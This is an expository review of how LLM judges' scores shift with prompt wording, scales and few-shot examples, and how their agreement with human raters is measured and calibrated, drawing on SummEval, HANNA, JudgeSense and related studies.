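# Prompt Sensitivity, Calibration and the Remaining Gap Between LLM Judges and Human Raters

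## LLM judges, human ratings and how their agreement is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade or compare pieces of text, usually the output of other models. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to test chatbots, summarisers and other text-writing systems because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, Yang and colleagues (2026) found LLM judges in more than 40% of the 2025 conference papers on dialogue generation that they surveyed.

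Prompt sensitivity means that an LLM judge can give the same text a different score when a designer rewords the instructions or swaps the graded examples in its prompt. The usual remedy is calibration, which is any adjustment of a judge's scores, probabilities or reported averages that leaves the model unchanged. Calibration is meant to keep grades stable when the prompt changes and to make them match the grades human raters would give. Checking either result requires careful measurement, because two common measures can rank the same pair of judges in opposite order.

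### Scoring and comparing

In direct scoring, the judge reads one text and returns a number on a fixed scale. The prompt can be very short. The one below is based on a template that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used for news summaries in *Aligning with Human Judgement*. A program fills in the parts in braces.

```
Below are a news article and a summary of it.
Article: {article}
Summary: {summary}
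How coherent is the summary? Give a whole number from 1 (incoherent)
to 5 (fully coherent). Write the number and nothing else.
```

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and names the better one:

```
Below are a news article and two summaries of it.
Article: {article}
Summary A: {first summary}
Summary B: {second summary}
Which summary is more coherent? Write A or B and nothing else.
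```

A pairwise comparison yields a preference but no score, so ranking a larger set takes many calls. Comparing every pair among sixteen summaries of one article takes 120 calls. Because some judges favour a text for its position, designers often run each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 240.

The designer chooses everything in these prompts except the texts, including the wording and how fully to define the criterion. The prompts above leave "coherent" undefined, but a longer one might define it in a paragraph or add a rubric that describes what earns each score. The scale need not run from 1 to 5. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave the same ten models scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The designer can also add few-shot examples, which are already graded items that show the judge how to grade, and in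 a comparison must decide which candidate comes first. The output can be a bare number, a number inside a structured record, or an explanation followed by a number.

Some designers calculate the judge's score from the probabilities the model assigns to every candidate for its next word, instead of having it write a number. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability. A judge that gives 60% to 3 and 40% to 4 then scores the text 3.4.

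### Where the human ratings come from

Measuring whether an LLM judge agrees with people requires texts that people have already rated. Researchers often use two public collections of such texts, one of news summaries and one of stories.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 summarisation systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts who had written about summarisation and five crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk gave each summary separate scores from 1 to 5 for coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps to the important content). In a second round, the experts reviewed any of their scores that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and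 they could see the other experts' scores as they did so.

The story collection, HANNA, comes from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). It contains 1,056 stories, with one by a person and ten by different systems for each of 96 prompts. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity, and the average of the three is the human score. That average can hide a lot of disagreement, as with one human-written story that got a 5, a 2 and a 4 for coherence.

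The summaries come from 2017–2019 systems and the stories from models of about the same generation, so both collections test judges on weaker writing than current models produce.

Agreement also depends on which people supply the average, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless it names the panel. Narayanan scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries with one judge, the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and compared the scores with each panel's. The correlation averaged 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. Narayanan tested only one family of models and one prompt, but Fabbri and colleagues had already found almost no correlation between the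 two panels, so no judge can closely match both.

### Error, order and chance

Write J for the judge's score on an item, H for the human score, and N for the number of items. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the two, and the signed bias is the same average with the direction left in:

MAE = (1/N) × sum of |J − H|

signed bias = (1/N) × sum of (J − H)

A positive bias means that the judge is too generous overall. A bias near zero can hide large errors, because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an example of this when they rated the sentiment of sentences on a scale of 1 to 7. TextBlob, an older rule-based program, had an average bias of only 0.02 points, compared with 0.07 for the LLM judges, but its error on individual sentences was larger.

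Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items, regardless of the exact scores. Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both run from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Many papers instead report Pearson's r, which uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line.

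Suppose five people rate five summaries from 1 to 5, and two judges score the same summaries.

| Summary | Human average | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| MAE | | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Signed bias | | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Spearman's ρ | | 1 | 0 |

Judge X is always exactly one point too high, so its MAE is 1, and its order is perfect. Judge Y has a third of the error and no bias, but its order has nothing to do with the human one. (With no ties, ρ is 1 − 6D/(N(N² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For Judge Y, D is 1 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 20, and ρ comes to 1 − 120/120 = 0.)

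Judge X is better for choosing the best of the five summaries, since Judge Y would pick number 2, the second worst. Judge Y is better for estimating the average quality of the system that wrote them, because it gives the correct average of 3.4, while Judge X gives 4.4. Someone who knows that Judge X scores a point too high can subtract the point, but no constant shift would fix Judge Y's ranking.

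Agreement on rank order can be measured in more than one way. Chhun and colleagues compute a story-level correlation, which compares the ranking of the competing stories for each prompt and then averages over prompts, and a system-level correlation, which averages each system's scores before comparing the systems. A judge can do well at ranking systems but badly at ranking individual stories, because averaging over 96 stories removes much of the error.

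When verdicts are categories such as "A" and "B", the natural measure is the share of items on which judge and human agree. It flatters judges whenever one answer is common. Liu and colleagues note that 86.7% of the SummEval summaries have a human score of 5 for consistency, so a judge that answered 5 every time, without reading anything, would agree with people on 86.7% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

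κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them without reading the items. For the judge that always gives a score of 5, both are 0.867, so kappa is zero.

Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement considerably. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with expert verdicts. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably does not explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts. The raw figures exclude every pair that the experts called a tie. Kappa probably includes those pairs, which would explain some of the drop.

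Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and to numerical scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be low even when raters give similar scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human-rights cases, three annotators were within one point of each other 87 to 91% of the time on scales of 1 to 5, but their alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09. This is probably because their ratings were clustered, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement.

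All these measures can also be calculated between two people, which gives inter-human agreement. On SummEval, the crowdworkers reached an alpha of 0.49. The experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in the round where they could see one another's scores, perhaps partly because they moved toward those scores as well as correcting mistakes. Chhun and colleagues report a related coefficient for the reliability of HANNA's three-person averages, between 0.28 and 0.56 depending on the criterion. Agreement is higher on simpler tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters reached an alpha of 0.86 on sentiment and 0.68 on toxicity. A judge's agreement with people should be read alongside such figures, since disagreement among the people limits how closely any judge can match them.

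### Stability and correctness

An LLM judge should be both stable and correct. It is stable if it returns the same verdict on the same text when the prompt changes, and correct, in the limited sense used here, if its verdict agrees with that of a particular panel of human raters. Calibration might achieve one without the other. Stability and correctness correspond to reliability and validity in measurement theory, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both of those terms to LLM judges.

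In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first test whether each judge's scores stay stable when the prompt is altered with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then compare only the stable judges with human raters. Testing stability first is sensible, but stability doesn't imply agreement with human raters, since a judge that scored everything 3 would also be stable.

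An LLM judge can score consistently and still disagree with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each with the same prompt. The model gave the identical score all three times on 97.3% of the answers. But its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with each other, and were 23 points too high on average. LLaMA-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and repeating a prompt is an easier test than rewording it, so the gap can't be assumed to be the same size for current judges.

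Norman and colleagues also tested newer and larger judges. Two of their 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but favoured one position on the page, which won about 69% and 63% of comparisons respectively. Every pair ran in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have produced 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within half a percentage point of that, so this bias is avoidable. Judges that agree with one another can still agree poorly with humans. In the human-rights study, three LLM judges had an alpha of 0.41 with one another on comprehensiveness, far above the annotators' 0.09, but each judge's rank correlation with the human consensus was only 0.16 to 0.33. Part of the reason is that the annotators agreed so little, which makes their consensus a poor target.

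A judge's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual verdicts change, which is easy to miss if only accuracy is measured. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked LLM judges whether answers to very hard exam questions were correct, and checked by hand the 47 items on which the judges disagreed most. On those items, changing the amount of detail in the prompt moved accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points but reversed 17.5% of the verdicts. Accuracy changed little because new mistakes largely replaced old ones.

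A good result on agreement with people doesn't settle whether a judge is stable across prompts, or vice versa, so each needs its own test. The one exception is a judge that matches people exactly on every text and under every prompt, which must also be stable.

Researchers often don't check LLM judges against human raters. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers on language generation from 2020 to 2025 and found 433 that used both an LLM judge and a human evaluation, of which 179 never compared the two. The other 254 make up fewer than 8% of all the papers examined. Vaugrante and Hagendorff repeat that figure as a share of the studies that use a judge, which makes the practice look worse than it is, because the 3,334 include papers with no judge. In the papers that made the comparison, average correlations ranged from 0.35, for criteria including fluency, to 0.71 for overall quality.

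## How far rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdicts

A change in verdict counts as prompt sensitivity only if the new prompt rewords the same question about the same text. If the new prompt sets a stricter standard, for example, a different verdict may show that the judge followed its instructions.

The definition also has to exclude randomness. An LLM normally picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on the same text. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. A judge is therefore sensitive to a rewording if the rewording changes the probabilities of its verdicts on a text, and one changed verdict doesn't prove that it has.

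### How often a judge disagrees with itself

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close, and about half of them produced hardly any disagreement. Some of the disagreement on the others may come from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. At temperature 0 the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. It didn't reach zero, probably because the provider's servers don't do the arithmetic exactly the same way every time.

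Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on ten of the pairs with two judges, using 20 runs for each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and judge. Randomness alone would probably have changed about one, since in Yagubyan's simulations a majority of 20 runs differed from the 50-run majority about 3% of the time. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording, and 20 cases is a small sample.

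### Measuring rewording against repetition

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test that compares rewording with repetition on every item. It uses 880 items, all with existing human labels, in four tasks:

- **Factuality:** is this statement correct? (250 statements from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions)
- **Coherence:** how coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5? (250 summaries from SummEval)
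- **Relevance:** which of two passages is more relevant to a search query? (250 pairs from TREC-COVID, a medical search collection)
- **Preference:** which of two chatbot answers is better? (130 pairs from MT-Bench)

Each task has five wordings of its instructions, and each item gets two of them. For factuality, one wording is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The statement stays the same. In the relevance and preference tasks, every pair also appears in both orders.

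The judge sees each item four times: with wording A, with wording A again, with wording B, and with wording B again. This gives two measures of agreement and the difference between them:

JSS across wordings = share of items with the same verdict under A and B

JSS on repetition = share of items with the same verdict when the wording stays the same

ΔJSS = JSS across wordings − JSS on repetition

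JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score, although a high score means the judge is stable. A ΔJSS of −0.10 means rewording changed the verdict on 10 more items per 100 than repetition did. The formula doesn't use the human labels, so it measures stability rather than correctness.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges from eight vendors, all but one at temperature 0. The table averages results across the judges whose verdicts were self-consistent on at least 90% of a task's items.

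| Task | Judges | Average ΔJSS | Standard error, grouped by vendor | Clearly beyond −0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | 0.010 | No |

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The last column applies the study's threshold for an effect large enough to matter in practice, a loss of more than 0.02. Bellibatlu and colleagues set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it isn't a fully independent standard.

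All four tasks pass if each of the 25 judges counts as separate evidence. But seven of them are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so they probably share sensitivities too, and seven of them provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger, and then only coherence and factuality pass. Preference narrowly misses, because its p-value rises from 0.042 to about 0.083 after correcting for testing four tasks at once. Relevance has a p-value of 0.106 even before that correction. The effects on these two tasks may still be real, but the evidence doesn't show that they are large enough to matter.

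Coherence stands out partly because it is graded on a five-point scale. A slight change in a judge's leaning can turn a 3 into a 4 but might not turn a YES into a NO. To test this, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged grades 4 and 5 into "high" and grades 1 to 3 into "low". The coherence effect shrank to −0.074, still the largest of the four but about 1.3 times the factuality effect instead of three times. Most of the changed grades had moved by a single point.

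Judges also differ a lot in how sensitive they are to rewording. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. Model size doesn't reliably predict stability, since the middle-sized of three Qwen3 models was the most stable on relevance.

The test includes no OpenAI model, and most of its judges are small or medium-sized. Nobody has independently checked that each pair of wordings asks the same question, although all twenty wordings are public and the two in each pair look very close.

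### What was wrong with the earlier version

An earlier version of JudgeSense is still in circulation, but its results are unreliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew it after reviewers found serious faults. It had only 75 items, which were written directly into the code, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks.

Two other faults distorted the scores in opposite directions. The correct answer came first in every pairwise comparison, so a judge that always answered A looked both accurate and perfectly stable. One factuality prompt asked whether the text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of YES and NO. When a judge correctly answered YES to one version of the prompt and NO to the other, the benchmark counted a change of verdict.

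The earlier work also concluded, based on three judges from one vendor, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. The current version withdraws that conclusion. With 25 judges, the differences between judges are about as large as those between tasks.

### How noise can hide sensitivity

A ΔJSS near zero can mean that a judge ignores the wording. It can also mean that the judge is so inconsistent that the effect of the wording doesn't show. Two judges on the coherence task illustrate the difference:

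| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade under both wordings | 0.668 | 0.628 |
| Same grade on repetition | 1.000 | 0.630 |
| ΔJSS | −0.332 | −0.002 |

Rewording the prompt changed Llama's grade on 83 of the 250 summaries. Llama never changed a grade when the prompt stayed the same, so the wording explains all 83 changes. DeepSeek changed 93 grades when the prompt was reworded, but about as many when it stayed the same. Its ΔJSS is therefore almost zero, even though it changed more grades than Llama did.

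The formula explains why noise has this effect. Suppose a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under wording A and q_k under wording B. The chance of the same verdict under both wordings is the sum of p_k × q_k. The chance of the same verdict on repetition is the sum of p_k² for wording A and the sum of q_k² for wording B, and the formula uses the average of the two. Subtracting gives:

expected ΔJSS = −½ × sum of (p_k − q_k)²

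Squaring makes small differences in probability almost disappear. Suppose a rewording lowers two judges' probability of YES from 60% to 40%, so that the most likely verdict changes from YES to NO. The first judge always returns its most likely verdict, so its verdicts differ across the two wordings but stay the same when either wording is repeated, and its ΔJSS is −1. The second judge samples its verdicts from these probabilities, so they match 48% of the time across wordings and 52% on repetition, and its ΔJSS is only −0.04.

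The formula also shows that the expected ΔJSS is negative unless the two wordings produce identical probabilities. A negative value is therefore not very informative, and the size of the effect matters more.

Because of this problem, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when the judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs is below 0.90. This excludes 11 of 98 results, including DeepSeek's on coherence. Including every judge would shrink the coherence effect somewhat, to −0.158, but wouldn't change the overall conclusions.

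Noise can also come from the software around the model. When the same study ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement on coherence across different wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. Its agreement when the same wording was repeated fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore appeared to shrink from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge had become less stable.

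### Smaller effects on average scores

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design choices usually make little difference to a judge's average scores. For the sentiment and toxicity ratings, they combined their ten models and four scales with three prompts, for 120 designs per task. The shortest prompt was a brief instruction, and the longer ones added explanations and graded examples.

After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, designs scored an average of 0.11 points too high or too low compared with human raters, and only 7% were off by more than 0.3 points. Changing the level of detail in the prompt moved a judge's average score by 0.05 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity.

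The largest shift from changing the scale alone was 0.93 points, for toxicity. It came mainly from the scale that runs from −3 to 3, and without that scale the largest shift was 0.29 points. A judge may use 0 to mean "not toxic", but 0 is the midpoint of this scale, equivalent to a 4 out of 7. A designer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a scale whose numbers have an obvious meaning.

The judges could see the official answers when they marked the 600 answers to exam questions. Their accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, but the mix of errors changed. Across all the judges, lenient errors, in which a judge accepted a wrong answer, fell from about 330 (81.3% of all errors) with the shortest prompt to 249 (52.4%) with the longest. Errors in which a judge rejected a correct answer rose from about 76 to 226.

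Part of that change probably comes from judges following a new instruction, which isn't prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The longest prompt tells the judge to reject an answer if it contains one critical error, even if the final result looks plausible, so the judge may become stricter after reading it.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff don't report a test that repeats the same prompt, so their figures include some randomness. Changing the level of detail in the prompt reversed 2.5% of verdicts on average. Changing how much the model reasoned before it answered reversed 2.0%, with no clear effect on accuracy or leniency. If most of that 2.0% is noise, the level of detail itself had little effect on the number of reversals. Unlike the change in reasoning, though, the longer prompt pushed verdicts consistently towards rejection.

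### Why the two studies differ

The two results are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. JudgeSense counts every changed verdict, while changes in opposite directions cancel in an average, as errors do in the signed bias. The difference can be large. In the ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the average design was off by 0.11 points overall but by 0.49 points on a typical sentence.

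The tasks differ too. Comparing an exam answer with the official one is easier than deciding how coherent a summary is, and the JudgeSense factuality task doesn't supply a correct answer. In the Vaugrante and Hagendorff study, design choices mattered more for toxicity, on which people agreed less, than for sentiment. But subjectivity can't explain everything, because in JudgeSense rewording affected preferences between chatbot answers slightly less than it affected factuality verdicts, although preference is the more subjective question.

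Five models appear in both studies, so the choice of models explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. How the studies ran the models may matter more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff let the models reason before answering, while Bellibatlu and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. No experiment has compared the two settings on the same rewordings, so it isn't clear how much this contributes.

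Stability can also vary between criteria for the same judge. Choi and colleagues estimated how closely each judge's scores track the quality of the text, and how much this varied between versions of the prompt. They treat a variation below 0.10 as acceptable. On SummEval, GPT-4o's variation was 0.05 for consistency but 0.29 for coherence, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.92 for consistency and 0.06 for coherence. A judge that is stable on one criterion therefore still needs to be tested on the others.

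A sensible prompt is probably enough for measuring the average sentiment of a thousand sentences. Wording is a greater concern when someone acts on individual grades for a vague criterion or compares two systems of nearly equal quality. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewordings meant to keep the same meaning sometimes reversed the ranking of the models being evaluated. The judges' verdicts also varied more across rewordings than verdicts did among the human annotators in its user study.

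### Whether sensitivity is an artefact of scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that answer questions, argues that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity because they score answers badly. One common scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Another searches the model's reply for exact wording. Either method can mark a correct answer as wrong when a new prompt changes how the model phrases it.

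One study tested seven models with 12 prompts on each of six benchmarks. When answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, the Gemma 2 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, but it fell to 0.5 points when an LLM judge compared the written answers with the correct ones. The ranking of four open models also varied much less between prompts with the judge, as the average rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

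Two checks support their explanation. Three students marked a sample of the answers by hand and agreed closely with the LLM judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic method could already recognise equivalent answers, accuracy was stable without a judge.

On 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions in the hand-marked sample, at least one of the 12 prompts still changed whether Gemma 2 was right. Its overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, as in the judge studies.

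Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this argument concerns the model under test, not the judge. Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models that answered the questions but not the judge's instructions. Their judge also had an easy task, since it only matched answers to a reference. Their results show that a good judge can remove a false appearance of sensitivity in other models, but not that the judge's own verdicts would stay the same if its instructions were reworded.

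That reply is right about the main point, but poor scoring can also affect studies of judges. JudgeSense accepts only answers in a strict format and counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, the kind of rigid matching that Hua and colleagues criticise. This clearly mattered on the relevance task, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unreadable answer 33% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity was a formatting problem. The 90% rule excludes that result from the averages.

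The evidence that rewording changes judges' verdicts is strongest for coherence, where the effect is largest. Formatting can't explain that effect, because fewer than 1% of each judge's coherence answers were unreadable. It might explain part of the smaller effect on relevance, since several judges still included in that average gave unreadable answers 5% to 9% of the time.

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), Arabzadeh and Clarke asked 15 researchers and 15 LLMs to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They used 72 of the 90 prompts with three LLM judges and compared the verdicts with official human labels.

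When GPT-4o had to choose the more relevant of two passages, it agreed with the human labels 85% of the time under the LLM-written prompts, with almost no variation. Under the human-written prompts, it averaged only 58%, with a standard deviation of about 37 points. That spread suggests that some prompts failed almost completely while others worked well. A prompt could fail this way if it led the judge to always choose the passage in the same position, because Arabzadeh and Clarke counted a success only when the judge chose the better passage in both orders.

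They conclude that judgements graded from 0 to 3 are the most sensitive to the prompt. But in their own figures for the human-written prompts, all three judges' agreement varied much less on graded judgements than on yes-or-no judgements or comparisons. For the two smaller judges, this is partly because graded agreement was low with nearly every prompt, so it could not fall much further.

The prompts in that study also differed in more than wording, since each prompt's writer decided how to explain relevance. UMBRELA, an existing prompt based on the one Microsoft uses for Bing, worked most consistently for graded judgements. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that it works well because it breaks relevance down into narrower questions, which leaves less open to interpretation.

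## How the examples in the prompt change a judge's scores

Few-shot examples show a judge how to use the scale. An instruction to score coherence from 1 to 5 doesn't specify how bad a summary must be to get a 2, and including an example summary scored 2 partly clarifies this. But examples can also pull scores towards the grades they contain, regardless of the new text's quality.

A designer has to decide how many examples to include, which ones, and in what order. Each decision can affect the scores on its own, but many studies change two at once or also change the instructions.

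### Three biases found in GPT-3

The best-known evidence that examples can distort answers comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). It tested GPT-3, a 2020 model not trained to follow instructions, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. With one small version of GPT-3, reordering the same four example reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples.

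GPT-3 was classifying reviews rather than judging the quality of a text, but a judge's prompt can have the same structure:

```
Grade each summary for coherence from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent).
Summary: {first example}
Grade: 4
Summary: {second example}
Grade: 4
Summary: {third example}
Grade: 2
Summary: {summary to grade}
Grade:
```

Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to three biases. One of them, majority-label bias, is a preference for answers that appear often in the examples. Two of the three grades above are 4s, so a judge with this bias would give too many 4s. The bias was strongest with only one example, because GPT-3 often just repeated that example's label. On one topic-classification task, adding a single example lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

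Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. The last example above has a score of 2, so this bias pulls scores towards 2, while majority-label bias pulls them towards 4. Recency bias can be the stronger one. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive.

Common-token bias makes a model more likely to answer with words that were frequent in its training text, so it doesn't depend on the examples. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". For a judge, the bias would matter most if the grades were words, since "good" is much more common than "cogent".

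Together, these biases mostly shifted all of GPT-3's answers in the same direction. With one prompt, it gave many negative reviews more than a 50% chance of being positive. Raising the cut-off to 68% would have made it 94% accurate, so GPT-3 could tell the reviews apart even though the prompt had shifted its probabilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the shift with a meaningless input and removing it, which is an early form of calibration.

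### How many examples

Adding examples to the prompt can make a judge more consistent without bringing it closer to human raters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the two answers on 65.0% of pairs without examples and 77.5% with them. Its agreement with human raters stayed about the same.

GPT-3.5's consistency rose too, from 46.2% to 55.0%, but its position bias changed direction. Without examples, it favoured the first answer in 50.0% of pairs and the second in 1.2%. With examples, it favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%. Majority-label or recency bias could cause a reversal like this, though the experiment didn't test for either.

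Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, compared GPT-4's grades with the majority verdict of three human raters on about 2,750 texts in English and eight other languages. Giving GPT-4 between two and six fixed examples with human grades didn't significantly change its agreement with the raters. The test left little room for improvement, because the raters gave most texts top grades and so did GPT-4, even without the examples.

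*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) included one example for each possible grade, choosing texts on which the human raters agreed. Again, agreement with people barely improved in most cases. The main exception was Claude 3 Sonnet on the fluency of SummEval summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Random guessing among five grades would match about 20% of the time, well above 4.5%, so without examples Claude was probably using different numbers from the raters for similar summaries, an error that examples can correct.

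There is some evidence that examples improve newer models' ratings. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings, the average bias relative to human raters fell from 0.21 points with the shortest prompt, which had no examples, to 0.12 with the longest, which had more than three. Alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.941. For sentiment, alpha stayed at about 0.96 with every prompt.

The longer prompts also contained more detailed instructions, so the toxicity gain can't be credited to the examples alone. These prompts made clear what the numbers on the −3 to 3 scale mean, which probably explains part of the gain.

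The benefit also depends on the judge. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine kinds of prompt, including one with a high-quality and a low-quality example, on four open models in 27 languages. The choice of prompt alone explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, but its interaction with the choice of judge explained 5.6%, because the same change in prompt affected judges differently.

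One of the four judges, Gemma 3 27B, was unusually harsh without examples, giving human-written reference answers an average of 2.29 out of 5. Its scores fell within the other judges' range under the other kinds of prompt, some of which contained no graded texts, so examples were not the only way to correct its use of the scale. On the collections with human ratings, the prompt whose scores correlated best with those ratings assigned the judge a role instead of giving it examples.

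Researchers have done less testing of what happens when a prompt goes from a few examples to many. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o's repeated evaluations agreed with one another more as the number of examples rose, but almost only when each example came with a model-written explanation of its grade. This result does not show whether GPT-4o also agreed more with human raters.

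### One scored example as an anchor

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how a single scored example affects a much newer judge, GPT-5.4. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,753 questions, each with four responses, one of them correct. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and succeeded on a question only if it gave the correct response the highest score, with no tie.

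Before each response to be scored, the prompt showed an example with a different question, a response and its score. The example response was either correct ("high") or incorrect ("low"). Other versions of the prompt showed one of each, or took the example from a different category, such as safety instead of mathematics.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy with one score | Accuracy with the average of eight scores |
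|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One high, one low | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per response, every version with an example beat the version without one by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the results don't clearly show that one kind of example is better than another. Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category helped more, raising accuracy to 74.7%.

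Lail and Markham found that the examples made almost no difference once they averaged eight scores per response. They suggest that an example helps the judge use the scale more consistently, which averaging already does. Without an example, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie when the judge gave one score per response, and averaging reduced that to 4.5%.

These results don't rule out strong anchoring, because all four responses to a question were scored with the same example in the prompt. An example that lowered every score by a point would not change which response won. The results also don't show whether examples bring a judge closer to human ratings. Success meant choosing the benchmark's correct answer, and the example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself, so it carried no information about how people use the scale.

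Measuring an anchor's effect directly requires comparing average scores with and without it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) makes this comparison for judges that grade successive revisions of the same work from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt includes a randomly chosen score below 4, presented as the grade from an earlier round. In another, the prompt says only that the work is a revision, which separates the effect of that label from the effect of the added details.

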